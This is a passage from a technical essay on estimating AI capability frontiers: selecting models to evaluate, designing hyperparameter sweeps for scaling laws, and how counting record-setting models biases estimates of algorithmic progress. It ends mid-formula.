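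Closed models can't do much to fill this gap, because most of them have no compute figure and an analyst can't assign a model to a bin without one. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon, which is the evaluator METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time. At a quantile level of 0.98, we would expect 2% of systems to be above the boundary, or 0.14 systems out of seven.

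Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to closed models with known compute. The sigmoid and I-spline boundaries were similar on GPQA Diamond, and more compute brought no visible gain on MATH Level 5. But both curves were fitted to the same few models, so their similarity doesn't show that either would predict the next model's performance.

### Choosing which models to evaluate

Running thousands of models through six benchmarks is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also ask which models to evaluate when the budget covers only some of them. They assume the cost of evaluating a model is proportional to its number of parameters.

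Their method starts from how sensitive the fitted curve is to each of its four parameters. For a model with log compute z, let the vector j(z) contain the amount by which the boundary at z would move if each parameter increased slightly. The information matrix for a chosen set of models S is

M(S) = sum of j(zᵢ) j(zᵢ)ᵀ over the models in S

The inverse of this matrix measures how uncertain the parameters are. The uncertainty of the boundary in the middle of bin b is then approximately proportional to

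v_b = j(z_b)ᵀ M(S)⁻¹ j(z_b)

A design that makes the average of v_b as small as possible is called I-optimal. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for spreading evaluations across the bins, so the full objective is to maximise

−(average of v_b) + λ × sum of log(n_b + ε)

where n_b is the number of chosen models in bin b, ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and λ sets how much balance matters. This λ is separate from the penalty weight in the curve fit. Because of the logarithm, a second model in a bin adds about 0.69 to the sum, while a hundred-and-first adds only 0.01.

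Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they choose models one at a time. They first fit a rough curve to the two models at the extremes of the compute range and up to two near the middle of the sigmoid's rise. They then keep adding the model with the largest gain in the objective per unit of cost until the budget runs out. After the rough fit, the method needs only each model's size and training compute, so they can choose the remaining models without evaluating them first.

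In the running example, balancing the sample across compute levels makes the estimated slope more precise. Suppose an analyst can evaluate 100 of the 625 models and fits a straight line. A random 100 would include about 80 from the lowest compute level, and the standard formula gives a typical error of 0.042 in the slope. Taking all 25 models from the top two levels, plus 25 from 10²³ FLOP and 50 from 10²², cuts the error to 0.025. With all 625 models, the error is 0.017.

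But on average, only two of the 100 would exceed the true 0.98-quantile, far too few for the formula to be reliable. The information matrix has the same weakness, because it depends on how many models there are at each compute level but doesn't account for how few are near the boundary. It also assumes that scores are equally spread out at every level.

### How much of the budget is enough

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, error on the next period's models fell quickly as the evaluation budget grew, then levelled off somewhere between 20% and 50% of the budget needed to evaluate every model. They conclude that about 20% nearly recovers the boundary estimated from all the models, and that 5% is enough for GPQA and MuSR. These two benchmarks also had the smallest gaps between the median and the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP, which may be why a few models were enough.

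In a rerun of the released code, the boundary estimated with 20% of the budget differed from the full-data one by 0.02 on average across the six benchmarks, and by 0.04 on MATH Level 5. With 5%, the average difference was 0.045, but only 0.011 on GPQA and 0.024 on MuSR. A difference of 0.02 may be fine for rough planning, but coverage was affected more. Its average error across bins in the next period was 5.2 percentage points with 20% of the budget, compared with 2.9 with all of it.

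The rerun also tested randomly chosen models at the same budgets. At 20%, random choice gave an average difference of 0.018, slightly better than the balanced design, and it was also better at 5%, 10% and 50%. With only three random draws per test, these results don't prove that random choice is superior. But they suggest that the savings come mainly from the leaderboard having many similar models, and there is little evidence so far that careful selection adds much.

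A group's share of the evaluation budget can also differ greatly from its share of the models. Judging by the sizes in their names, the 339 early-2025 derivatives with 3 billion parameters or fewer make up 30% of the listed models but only 6% of the evaluation cost. The ten derivatives of Llama-2-70B cost more to evaluate than all 339 combined. Llama-3-8B used almost as much training compute as Llama-2-70B, so a method that selects models by gain per unit of cost will nearly always choose derivatives of the smaller model. This saves money but mostly leaves out large, briefly trained models, which may perform differently from small models trained for longer.

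In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study which training runs to pay for when fitting a scaling law, and their method might improve the choice of models to evaluate. Standard designs calculate uncertainty around one best-fitting curve. Li and colleagues keep several plausible curves and favor experiments that would distinguish them in the region they want to predict. Across 65 scaling laws, this beat the standard designs and often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the data at about 10% of the cost. Several curves can be plausible for a frontier too, since sigmoids with very different ceilings can pass through the same points at low compute. Zhang and colleagues weight all bins equally, but an analyst who mainly wants to predict the performance of large models could give the highest-compute bins more weight.

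### Balance cannot add models

In the running example, the balance term gives high priority to the five models at 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the analyst has evaluated all five, the term would give a sixth higher priority than another model at a crowded level, but there isn't a sixth. Evaluating fewer models at 10²² FLOP makes the counts more equal without adding any information at 10²⁵.

Giving the five models more weight in the fit doesn't help either. If each one counts as 100 models, the curve follows those five scores more closely, including whatever luck they contain. Testing them on more questions reduces the measurement error in each score, but it can't show what a sixth developer would have achieved.

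At a compute level with few models, people can use little compute to add derivatives by fine-tuning the existing base models. But learning how much base models trained with the same compute can differ requires training more base models at that level.

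## Designing a training sweep so that every scale is searched well enough

A team that trains its own base models can decide how many to train at each level of compute and how thoroughly to search for good settings. Such teams usually measure loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving a low probability to the actual next token. Lower loss is better, so the frontier is now the lowest loss achievable at each scale, and the best run is the one with the lowest loss instead of the highest score.

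In the running example, comparing the best of five models at each level gives the right slope because scores have the same spread at every level. In training sweeps the spread usually differs between levels, because good settings are rarer for small models than for large ones.

### An old disagreement about model size

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of parameters for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power 0.88. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 7.6 times as large on 1.3 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, concluded from over 400 models that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Both would grow as compute to the power 0.5, so ten times the compute would mean about 3.2 times as much of each.

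Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs on two text datasets (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, 2024).

| Step | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
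| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size (without decay) | 0.50–0.52 |

The final-layer correction adds compute that Kaplan's team left out of their count. That layer's compute is a small share of the total for large models but most of it for the smallest. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows how much this omission matters by simulating data from Chinchilla's loss formula and analysing them with Kaplan's parameter count and model sizes. The resulting exponent is close to 0.73, the figure Kaplan's team reached after adjusting for batch size.

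Most of the remaining difference comes from uneven tuning. Training starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At low compute, models of the best size would have finished training before the warmup ended. The team also used one batch size throughout, which left small models with only a few hundred adjustments.

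Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at the lowest compute levels, but made little difference at the highest. (Cutting the loss by 0.5 nats multiplies the probability the model gives the correct token by about 1.65, on a geometric average.) A frontier through the untuned runs would therefore fall too steeply as compute increases.

The loss curve alone would not have revealed the problem. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the extra loss from poor tuning almost exactly offset the effect of undercounting compute, so the original loss curve nearly matched the fully corrected one.

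### Why loss is quadratic near the best settings

To judge whether they have searched a scale well enough, researchers need to know how quickly the best loss found approaches the lowest possible loss. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues worked this out for random search, which draws each hyperparameter (training setting) at random from a fixed range.

If only the learning rate matters, the loss near the best value rises with the square of the distance from it, because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the increase in loss. With several settings, the same is true in every direction, although the loss rises steeply in some directions and barely at all in others.

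The chance of a good run follows from this. Settings whose loss is within g of the best lie within a distance proportional to √g. If one direction matters, the share of random settings that are this good is proportional to √g. If two matter, the good settings fill an ellipse, and the share is proportional to g. For γ directions it is proportional to g^(γ/2), so the share of runs with a loss of y or less is

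F(y) = ((y − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2)

Real runs also depend on the random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Lourie and colleagues add normally distributed noise to account for this and call the result the noisy quadratic distribution. It has four parameters:

- α is the average loss at the best settings, which is the frontier at that scale.
- β is the loss at which the formula reaches 100%. A smaller β − α means that runs cluster more tightly near the best.
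- γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions that matter near the best settings.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise from random seeds.

γ is often much smaller than the number of settings in the search. Lourie and colleagues estimated it at 2 for three image-recognition networks with seven settings each, and at 1 for two language models with five.

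The ceiling estimators from economics rely on an assumption about how observations thin out near the ceiling. Here the geometry determines the form of that thinning, so only γ has to be estimated.

### Testing the formula

Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models with random settings on each of three tasks. The noisy quadratic matched the best 44% of runs when pre-training a small Llama model (33 million parameters), the best 57% when fine-tuning the language model DeBERTaV3 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the best 34% when training the network ResNet18 to classify images. These shares are large enough that the formula describes the typical progress of a search after only one or two tries.

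They also checked the assumption about noise by retraining each of eight ResNet18 settings, ranging from bad to the best found, 128 times. The error rates followed a normal distribution at every setting except the worst. Bad settings had more variable results, but the standard deviation was constant at about 0.12 percentage points from roughly the middle of the range upwards.

Few researchers can do 1,024 runs, so Lourie and colleagues repeated the analysis with 48 from each task. The assumed shape extended the confidence bands past 48 tries but improved the central estimates much less, because an unrepresentative sample skewed these estimates in the same way as the distribution-free ones. The researchers also chose by eye where the formula starts to apply, so another analyst might get somewhat different limits.

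### Small models need more tries

In 2026, Lourie and colleagues ran random searches on language models of seven sizes, from 4 million (4M) to 268 million parameters. They tried 867 configurations at 4M, 826 to 934 at each of the next three sizes, 128 each at 67M and 134M, and 64 at 268M. They doubled the training text each time they doubled the model size, so each run needed about four times as much compute as one at the previous size. The 867 smallest runs used about 0.2% of the total compute, while the 64 largest used about half.

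They then fitted scaling laws to the four smallest sizes, using only some of the configurations, and compared the predictions with the best results from the whole sweep at larger sizes. The table shows how the outcome depended on the number of configurations. The last two columns follow from another of their measurements, that the share of settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4M to 28.1% at 134M. (A loss 0.1 bits higher means about 7% less probability for each correct character.)

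| Configurations per size | Scaling law | Chance that none is within 0.1 bits, 4M | Chance that none is within 0.1 bits, 134M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | Unreliable | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | Visible but imprecise | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 256 | Accurate | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A sweep with 16 tries at each size has a 27% chance of missing all the good settings at 4M, but only a 0.5% chance at 134M. For a 95% chance of at least one good run, a team needs 37 tries at 4M and 10 at 134M.

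At 64 tries, the search nearly always finds a setting within 0.1 bits of the best, but the law is still imprecise because 0.1 bits is a loose standard. The law from the full sweep predicted the best loss at 268M to within about 0.005 bits, and errors of 0.1 bits at the small sizes would be about 20 times as large.

The estimated γ also fell as models grew, eventually reaching 1, while adding training data affected it less than increasing model size did. These results come from one set of search ranges and one way of setting up the model. Some developers rescale the learning rate and initial parameters so that the best settings stay the same as models grow, and Lourie and colleagues say that γ might behave differently with this rescaling.

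Other choices mattered less than the number of tries. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law, which seems to conflict with Porian and colleagues' finding that the counting method shifts the exponent by more than 0.1. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. The best loss changes little when a model is somewhat too large or too small for its compute, so a law can predict loss well and still be wrong about the best model size.

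### How fast the gap closes

The formula for F(y) shows how far the best of M runs is likely to be from the optimum. Leave out seed noise for now. The best run misses the optimum by more than g only if every run does, which has probability

(1 − (g / (β − α))^(γ/2))^M

This probability becomes small once we expect about one run within g of the optimum, which happens when M × (g / (β − α))^(γ/2) = 1. Solving for g gives the typical gap:

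g = (β − α) × M^(−2/γ)

For large M, the average gap is this value times a constant, which is 2 for γ = 1, 1 for γ = 2 and about 0.9 for γ = 3. The last column below, an example from the 2026 study's appendix, shows how many runs leave the same gap as 100 runs with γ = 2.

| γ | Gap after doubling the runs | Runs needed for the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of the old gap | 14 |
| 2 | 50% | 100 |
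| 3 | 63% | 858 |

One extra effective hyperparameter thus multiplies the cost of tuning by seven to nine.

The example assumes that β − α is the same at every scale, and the measured shares of good settings happen to support this. If γ is 2 at 4M, a share of 7.9% within 0.1 bits implies that β − α is 0.1/0.079, or 1.27 bits. If γ is 1 at 134M, a share of 28.1% implies 0.1/0.281², which is also 1.27. Such a close match is partly luck, but it allows a rough estimate of the average gap in bits per character:

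| Runs | Gap at 4M (γ = 2) | Gap at 134M (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |

With 16 runs at each size, the small model's gap is nine times the large model's. Reducing the gap at 4M to 0.005 bits, the full law's error at 268M, takes about 256 runs. This may be why Lourie and colleagues needed that many for an accurate law.

### How a gap at one scale moves the forecast

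Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to the best losses at K scales and extends it to a larger scale. Let u be the logarithm of scale, ū its average over the K scales, and u* its value at the target. The forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values, and the weight on scale j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / S

where S is the sum of the squared distances (u_j − ū)². The same weights apply whether the analyst fits the loss or its logarithm. For four equally spaced scales they are:

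| Forecast | Smallest scale | Second | Third | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three steps ahead | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

If the measured loss at the largest scale is 0.01 too high, the forecast one step ahead is also 0.01 too high. If the loss at the smallest scale is 0.01 too high, the fitted line becomes steeper and the forecast is 0.005 too low. Both errors have a larger effect on a forecast three steps ahead, which is the distance from 34M to 268M.

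Now suppose a team does 16 runs at each of the four scales, with γ = 2 at the two smaller ones and γ = 1 at the two larger ones. Using the gaps from the last table, the forecast one step ahead is off by

−0.5 × 0.075 + 0 × 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.008 + 1 × 0.008 = −0.025

The forecast loss is too low even though every measured loss is too high, so the team would expect its next model to perform better than even a well-tuned model probably would. This is the same mistake as drawing a frontier through Kaplan's untuned small models.

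### Dividing the budget

The appendix to the 2026 study combines the gaps and weights to work out how many runs each scale should get. It minimises the sum of |h_j| times the expected gap at each scale, subject to a fixed compute budget. At the best allocation, a little more compute would reduce this sum by the same amount wherever the team spent it. This gives

M_j = (2 |h_j| A_j / (γ_j λ c_j))^(γ_j / (γ_j + 2))

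where c_j is the cost of one run at scale j, A_j is β − α times the constant for γ_j, and λ is a number, the same for every scale, that the team adjusts until the total cost matches the budget.

In an example with the same four scales, each run uses four times as much compute as one at the scale below, and the total budget would be enough for 16 runs at every scale.

| Scale | Cost per run | Equal allocation | Better allocation | Share of budget |
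|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | 16 | 153 | 11% |
| Second | 4 | 16 | 1 | Under 1% |
| Third | 16 | 16 | 18 | 21% |
| Largest | 64 | 16 | 14 | 66% |

The sum of weighted gaps falls from 0.050 to 0.018 bits. Most of the improvement comes from the smallest scale, where 137 extra runs use only 10% of the budget. The largest scale gets fewer runs than any other except the second, but it still uses two thirds of the compute because its weight is highest.

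A single run at the second scale is too few in practice, because that scale's weight is zero only when the curve is a straight line and the target is exactly one step ahead. Loss curves usually flatten towards a minimum that more compute can't reduce, called the irreducible error, and a team can't detect this flattening without good measurements at the middle scales. Fifty runs at the second scale would use about 15% of the budget, which seems reasonable for checking the shape of the curve.

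Lourie and colleagues did not run this protocol, so nobody has shown that it beats a simpler rule. It also requires knowing γ in advance. They suggest assuming values and checking them afterwards, but estimating γ from a small pilot search at each of the smaller scales would be safer.

Tuning at small scale can also save compute at larger scales. Porian and colleagues tuned models of up to 108M parameters, fitted trends to the best learning rate and batch size, and used the trends to choose settings for models of up to 901M. Their tuning sweep used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, somewhat more than one of their scaling experiments. They say in hindsight that tuning models of up to 57M would have given similar settings with about a fourteenth of that compute.

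Low-compute runs cannot replace runs near the target scale. In a study of 65 scaling laws, Li and colleagues compared forecasts fitted to the runs their method selected with forecasts fitted to the low-compute and high-compute halves of the available runs. They measured accuracy on large held-out runs by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. The average R² was 0.79 for the selected runs, 0.61 for the high-compute half and 0.32 for the low-compute half. Fitting all the runs sometimes gave worse forecasts than fitting a selection, because a slightly wrong formula can fit the many low-compute runs well and the few large ones poorly.

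### Lucky seeds

Once a search is close to the optimum, a good setting with a lucky seed can have a loss below α, which would be impossible without seed noise. The more good settings a team tries, the more its best result tends to benefit from a lucky seed. If 100 ResNet18 runs all had equally good settings, the lowest error rate among them would on average be 0.30 percentage points below the true value.

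The gap then no longer shrinks as M^(−2/γ), because the best loss can pass α and keep falling. It falls slowly, since the noise is normal and a normal distribution has a light tail. The appendix mistakenly says that noise puts the search in the "heavy tail regime".

Unequal run counts can therefore reintroduce a mild version of the bias in leaderboard frontiers. Luck could lower the best loss by up to 2.7σ at the smallest scale, which has 153 runs, and by up to 1.7σ at the largest, which has 14. Retraining the best setting at each scale with new seeds and reporting the new runs' average corrects this, because luck in the original search doesn't affect that average. With four new runs, its standard error is half of σ. A team that lacks the compute to do this at the largest scale can instead use the estimate of α from a fitted noisy quadratic, which separates the noise from the effect of the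 settings.

The 2026 sweep kept the random seeds fixed and varied only the settings, so it doesn't directly show how much the best losses would change with other seeds. At 134M, the calculated gap after 64 runs is only 0.0006 bits, and seed noise could easily be larger.

### Choosing how to search

A method that uses earlier results to choose the next settings may find good ones sooner than random search. But its runs are not independent, so neither the noisy quadratic nor the distribution-free bands apply.

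*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares four ways of choosing runs: random search, two grid designs from the Chinchilla paper, and a Bayesian method that learns from earlier runs. It uses training runs from over 1,000 language models and over 1,000 models that match images to text. Statistical models fitted to these runs predict the loss of any new run in well under a second, which made it possible to repeat whole sweeps and compare each forecast with the result at 20 times the compute.

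The Bayesian method found good settings fastest, but random search overtook it as the budget grew. No combination of search method and extrapolation formula predicted loss best for both types of model. The Bayesian method forecast the best model size poorly because it concentrated its runs in a narrow region. The grids forecast it well because they cover a range of model sizes at each level of compute.

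These comparisons can reveal large differences between methods but not small ones, because the stand-in for language models has a typical error of 0.27 in predicting loss, far more than the gaps that careful tuning removes.

The search ranges matter as much as the method. Lourie and colleagues recommend sampling positive settings, such as the learning rate, on a logarithmic scale and keeping the ranges as narrow as possible without excluding the optimum. If the best runs cluster at the edge of a range, the team should widen it and search again, because much better settings may lie just outside.

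A smooth loss curve is another sign of good tuning. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, a power law that levels off fitted the tuned models' losses and extrapolated well, but it extrapolated poorly in the other experiments. When they trained a 901M-parameter model with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, its loss matched the predicted trend.

### How far ahead a good sweep can see

Even a well-tuned sweep gives reliable forecasts only fairly close to its data. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible error. Small models have error rates too far above the irreducible error to estimate it reliably.

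Assumptions about irreducible error can decide which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Pre-norm puts them before each block of computation, and post-norm puts them after. Pre-norm had better losses across the sizes they trained. When extrapolated to larger scales, post-norm overtook it if each design could have its own irreducible error, but not if both shared the same one. They could not tell from the runs which assumption was right, so they relied on the comparison at scales close to those they trained and on post-norm being harder to tune at every size.

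Loss also reliably predicts benchmark scores only while the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss had similar scores on several tasks, even when their sizes and designs differed, but this relationship fails when the training data changes. A sweep on one dataset can therefore estimate the frontier for a recipe very precisely without showing what a team with better data could achieve with the same compute.

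## Reading a moving frontier: better methods, more compute or more attempts

A training sweep shows what one recipe can do at one time. As developers find better recipes, the frontier moves. Forecasters use this movement to measure algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed score. Despite the name, this usually includes gains from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates, all of about three- or fourfold a year. Other recent estimates go as high as 60-fold.

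The difference matters a lot for laws with compute thresholds. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP today to train a model with some dangerous ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, developers will need about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, they will need less than 3 × 10²². *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year and argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds. It adds that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

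### A fivefold gain from nothing

An analyst converts a higher score into a compute saving by dividing the rise by the frontier's slope. In the running example, scores rise by 0.10 for each tenfold increase in compute, so a rise of 0.03 at fixed compute equals a saving of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about half the compute for the same score.

Suppose the number of models at 10²⁴ FLOP grows from 20 to 200 in a year, all drawn from the same distribution. The expected best score rises by 0.88 standard deviations, or 0.07. An analyst who compares the best scores would report a fivefold efficiency gain, although nobody has found a better method. If the analyst also estimated the slope from the best scores, it would be only 0.05, and the reported gain would be 25-fold.

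Many studies instead look for the model with the least training compute that passes a threshold. This is a sample minimum, and it has the same bias. In the running example, a model at 10²³ FLOP has a 0.6% chance of passing a threshold of 0.60. With 20 models at that level, the chance that at least one passes is 12%, and with 200 it is 71%. If one passes, the estimated compute needed for 0.60 drops to 10²³ FLOP, even though the average model still needs 10²⁵ FLOP.

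The record also falls when the number of releases per year stays constant, because analysts keep the old models in the sample. If developers release 20 models a year from an unchanging distribution, efficiency measured by the best model so far will appear to improve by an average of 1.7-fold in the second year and 1.3-fold in the third.

Real models differ enough in efficiency for this to matter. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold efficiency gap on MMLU-Pro between the 90th and 10th percentiles of major developers' models. On MATH Level 5, the gap is 186-fold. If efficiency is log-normally distributed, having ten times as many models would produce a spurious gain of about 3.6-fold on MMLU-Pro and sixfold on MATH Level 5.

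Counts on the leaderboard have changed by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues list 23 derivatives of Qwen2-7B up to June 2024 and 133 in the first three months of 2025. If scores are independent and the spread and slope match the running example, that increase alone would look like a 3.5-fold gain.

### The slope matters as much as the rise

Ho and colleagues measure progress on a capability index instead of a single benchmark. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

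σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks puts old and new models on one scale, even if they never took the same test.

They then relate capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the slope and b is a model's algorithmic quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

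The estimates of k within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families average 0.168. Each family has four models built with much the same methods and data. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of about sixfold.

Ho and colleagues describe a bias in the easier approach of taking the slope from all models with known compute. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line through all of them includes some of the improvement from better methods. In Ho and colleagues' data, using all models raises k to 0.22 and lowers the yearly gain to 2.7-fold.

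The within-family slope avoids this bias but depends on very few models. Llama 2's slope gives an estimated gain of fourfold a year and Llama 3.1's gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the estimates differ so much. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also used within-family slopes in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They found similar slopes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated a gain of about 3.5-fold a year.

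Developers also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, which can bias estimates of algorithmic progress (Whitfill 2025, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*). If developers with better methods use more data, a regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and understates progress, whereas if they use less data, it overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

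Whitfill also compares controlled experiments with an influential 2024 study that estimated a threefold gain each year. The exponent relating loss to data was about 0.37 in the experiments and about 0.04 in the study. As a first pass, this suggests that the study overstated the growth rate ninefold and that the yearly gain would be about 13% rather than threefold. But the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

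None of Ho and colleagues' estimates adjusts for the number of models. The sixfold figure uses models that were the most capable when released, so it depends on a running maximum. They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date and got a ninefold figure. That figure is more sensitive to the number of models, because any developer with an unusually efficient small model can set the record for b, while few can afford to compete for the most capable model.

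A growing number of releases can also make progress appear to accelerate. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate of frontier capability roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. Those simulations spread releases evenly over time, so they don't show how often a growing number of releases would lead to a false detection.

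### Splitting progress between compute, developers and time

Mertens and colleagues avoid records in their main regression, which is

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term captures lasting differences between companies, and the residual is specific to each model. Dividing a period's coefficient by 0.79 converts it to orders of magnitude of compute. Shared progress between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024) was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

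Because this is an average, adding more models from the same distribution doesn't inflate it, but it does depend on which developers are included. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only 2.2-fold, with a standard error too large to rule out no progress. Oddly, all the shared progress in the full sample came early, with a coefficient of 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last.

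They also use the regression to compare pairs of record-setting models. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the change in log-odds from the first model in each pair to the second.

| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Cheapest major-developer model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
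| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first pair, the top score rose from 30% to 85%, and the share of frontier performance explained by compute rose from 77% to 88%. This compares just two models and relies on the high estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. With Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the same coefficients, compute would contribute about 1.5 instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. On MATH Level 5, the share explained by compute fell slightly, from 75% to 73%. Compute still looks like the largest factor at the frontier, but there is little evidence that its share is rising.

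The 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% comes from the second pair, which starts with a Google model and ends with an Nvidia one. In the regression, Nvidia is about ten times more efficient than Google. So a factor of roughly ten comes from a different company holding the record, and the rest comes from the 7.5-fold shared progress.

Including small developers increases the fall to about 8,000-fold, but the larger number of models can't explain most of the difference. Going from 122 to 809 models with the same spread of efficiency would lower the expected minimum by less than threefold. In the regression, small developers are also less efficient on average than every major developer. The extra fall must come from a few exceptional models, whose results could reflect real advances, distillation, training on test questions or wrong compute figures.

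### The fastest estimates

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, he found every model that passed with less compute than any before it and fitted a line through these records. The compute needed to pass fell 16-fold a year at the median threshold and 57-fold a year in a weighted average.

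The higher figure depends heavily on one threshold. At a score of 45, six record-setting models released within seven months imply a 30,000-fold yearly fall. Leaving out that threshold cuts the weighted average to 25-fold. Scher points out that xAI's Grok 3 set the first record there and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it about a week later with far less compute, though methods had not advanced that much in a week. At a threshold of 10, the estimated yearly fall can range from 1.2-fold to ten million-fold depending on which single model is left out.

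Scher lists noisy compute estimates and outliers as weaknesses, but he doesn't adjust for the number of models. The first model in his data to pass the lowest threshold is GPT-4, in March 2023, and 80 models had passed it by the end of the data. Suppose methods never improved, efficiency varied as much as it does among major developers' models, and each developer used just enough compute to pass. The most efficient of 80 models would then need about 34 times less compute than a typical one. Spread over the 2.4 years between the first and last records, that would make the compute needed to pass fall about fourfold a year, compared with the measured 16-fold. This estimate is rough, because developers don't aim for a threshold like this, but it suggests that the number of models could explain a good part of the measured fall, though probably not all of it.

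GPT-4 is also a poor starting point because it scored 21.5, so its compute gives little indication of how much compute a score of 5 required at the time. Weaker models from the same period were missing from the data because they lacked a score or a compute estimate.

One of Scher's comparisons is less affected by these problems because both models come from the same developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about 11 times less training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of nearly 50-fold a year. But Scher chose both models because they were near the efficiency frontier, and the newer one produced about seven times as many tokens when answering. Some of the saving in training compute therefore came from using more inference compute.

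| Estimate | Yearly gain | Models compared | Number of models held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5-fold | All, by period | Not needed for an average |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Most capable so far | No |
| Ho and colleagues, algorithmic quality | 9-fold (3 to 40) | Most efficient so far | No |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | median 10-fold (2 to 400) | Cheapest so far in each capability range | No |
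| Scher | 16- to 57-fold | Cheapest so far above each threshold | No |

The estimates that depend most on records are the highest, as we would expect if model counts inflate them. They may also be higher for other reasons. Scher measures catch-up, which may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. His data also include reasoning models, which the regression by Mertens and colleagues leaves out.

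Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It discusses sparse data, models tuned to benchmarks and differences between developers, but not the growing number of models.

Experiments avoid the counting problem because researchers can train old and new methods side by side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) did this and found that the switch from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88% of its estimated gains on the log scale. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. According to Epoch AI, transformers needed 6 times less compute than LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

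If gains depend on scale like this, growing compute budgets can be mistaken for a steady stream of new methods, and a single yearly rate won't apply to every compute level. However, the study extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸, and it left out post-training.

### How far 13-billion-parameter models have come

A high quantile avoids much of the trouble with records. Zhang and colleagues fitted a 0.98-quantile that depends on model size and release date:

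logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx g(t)

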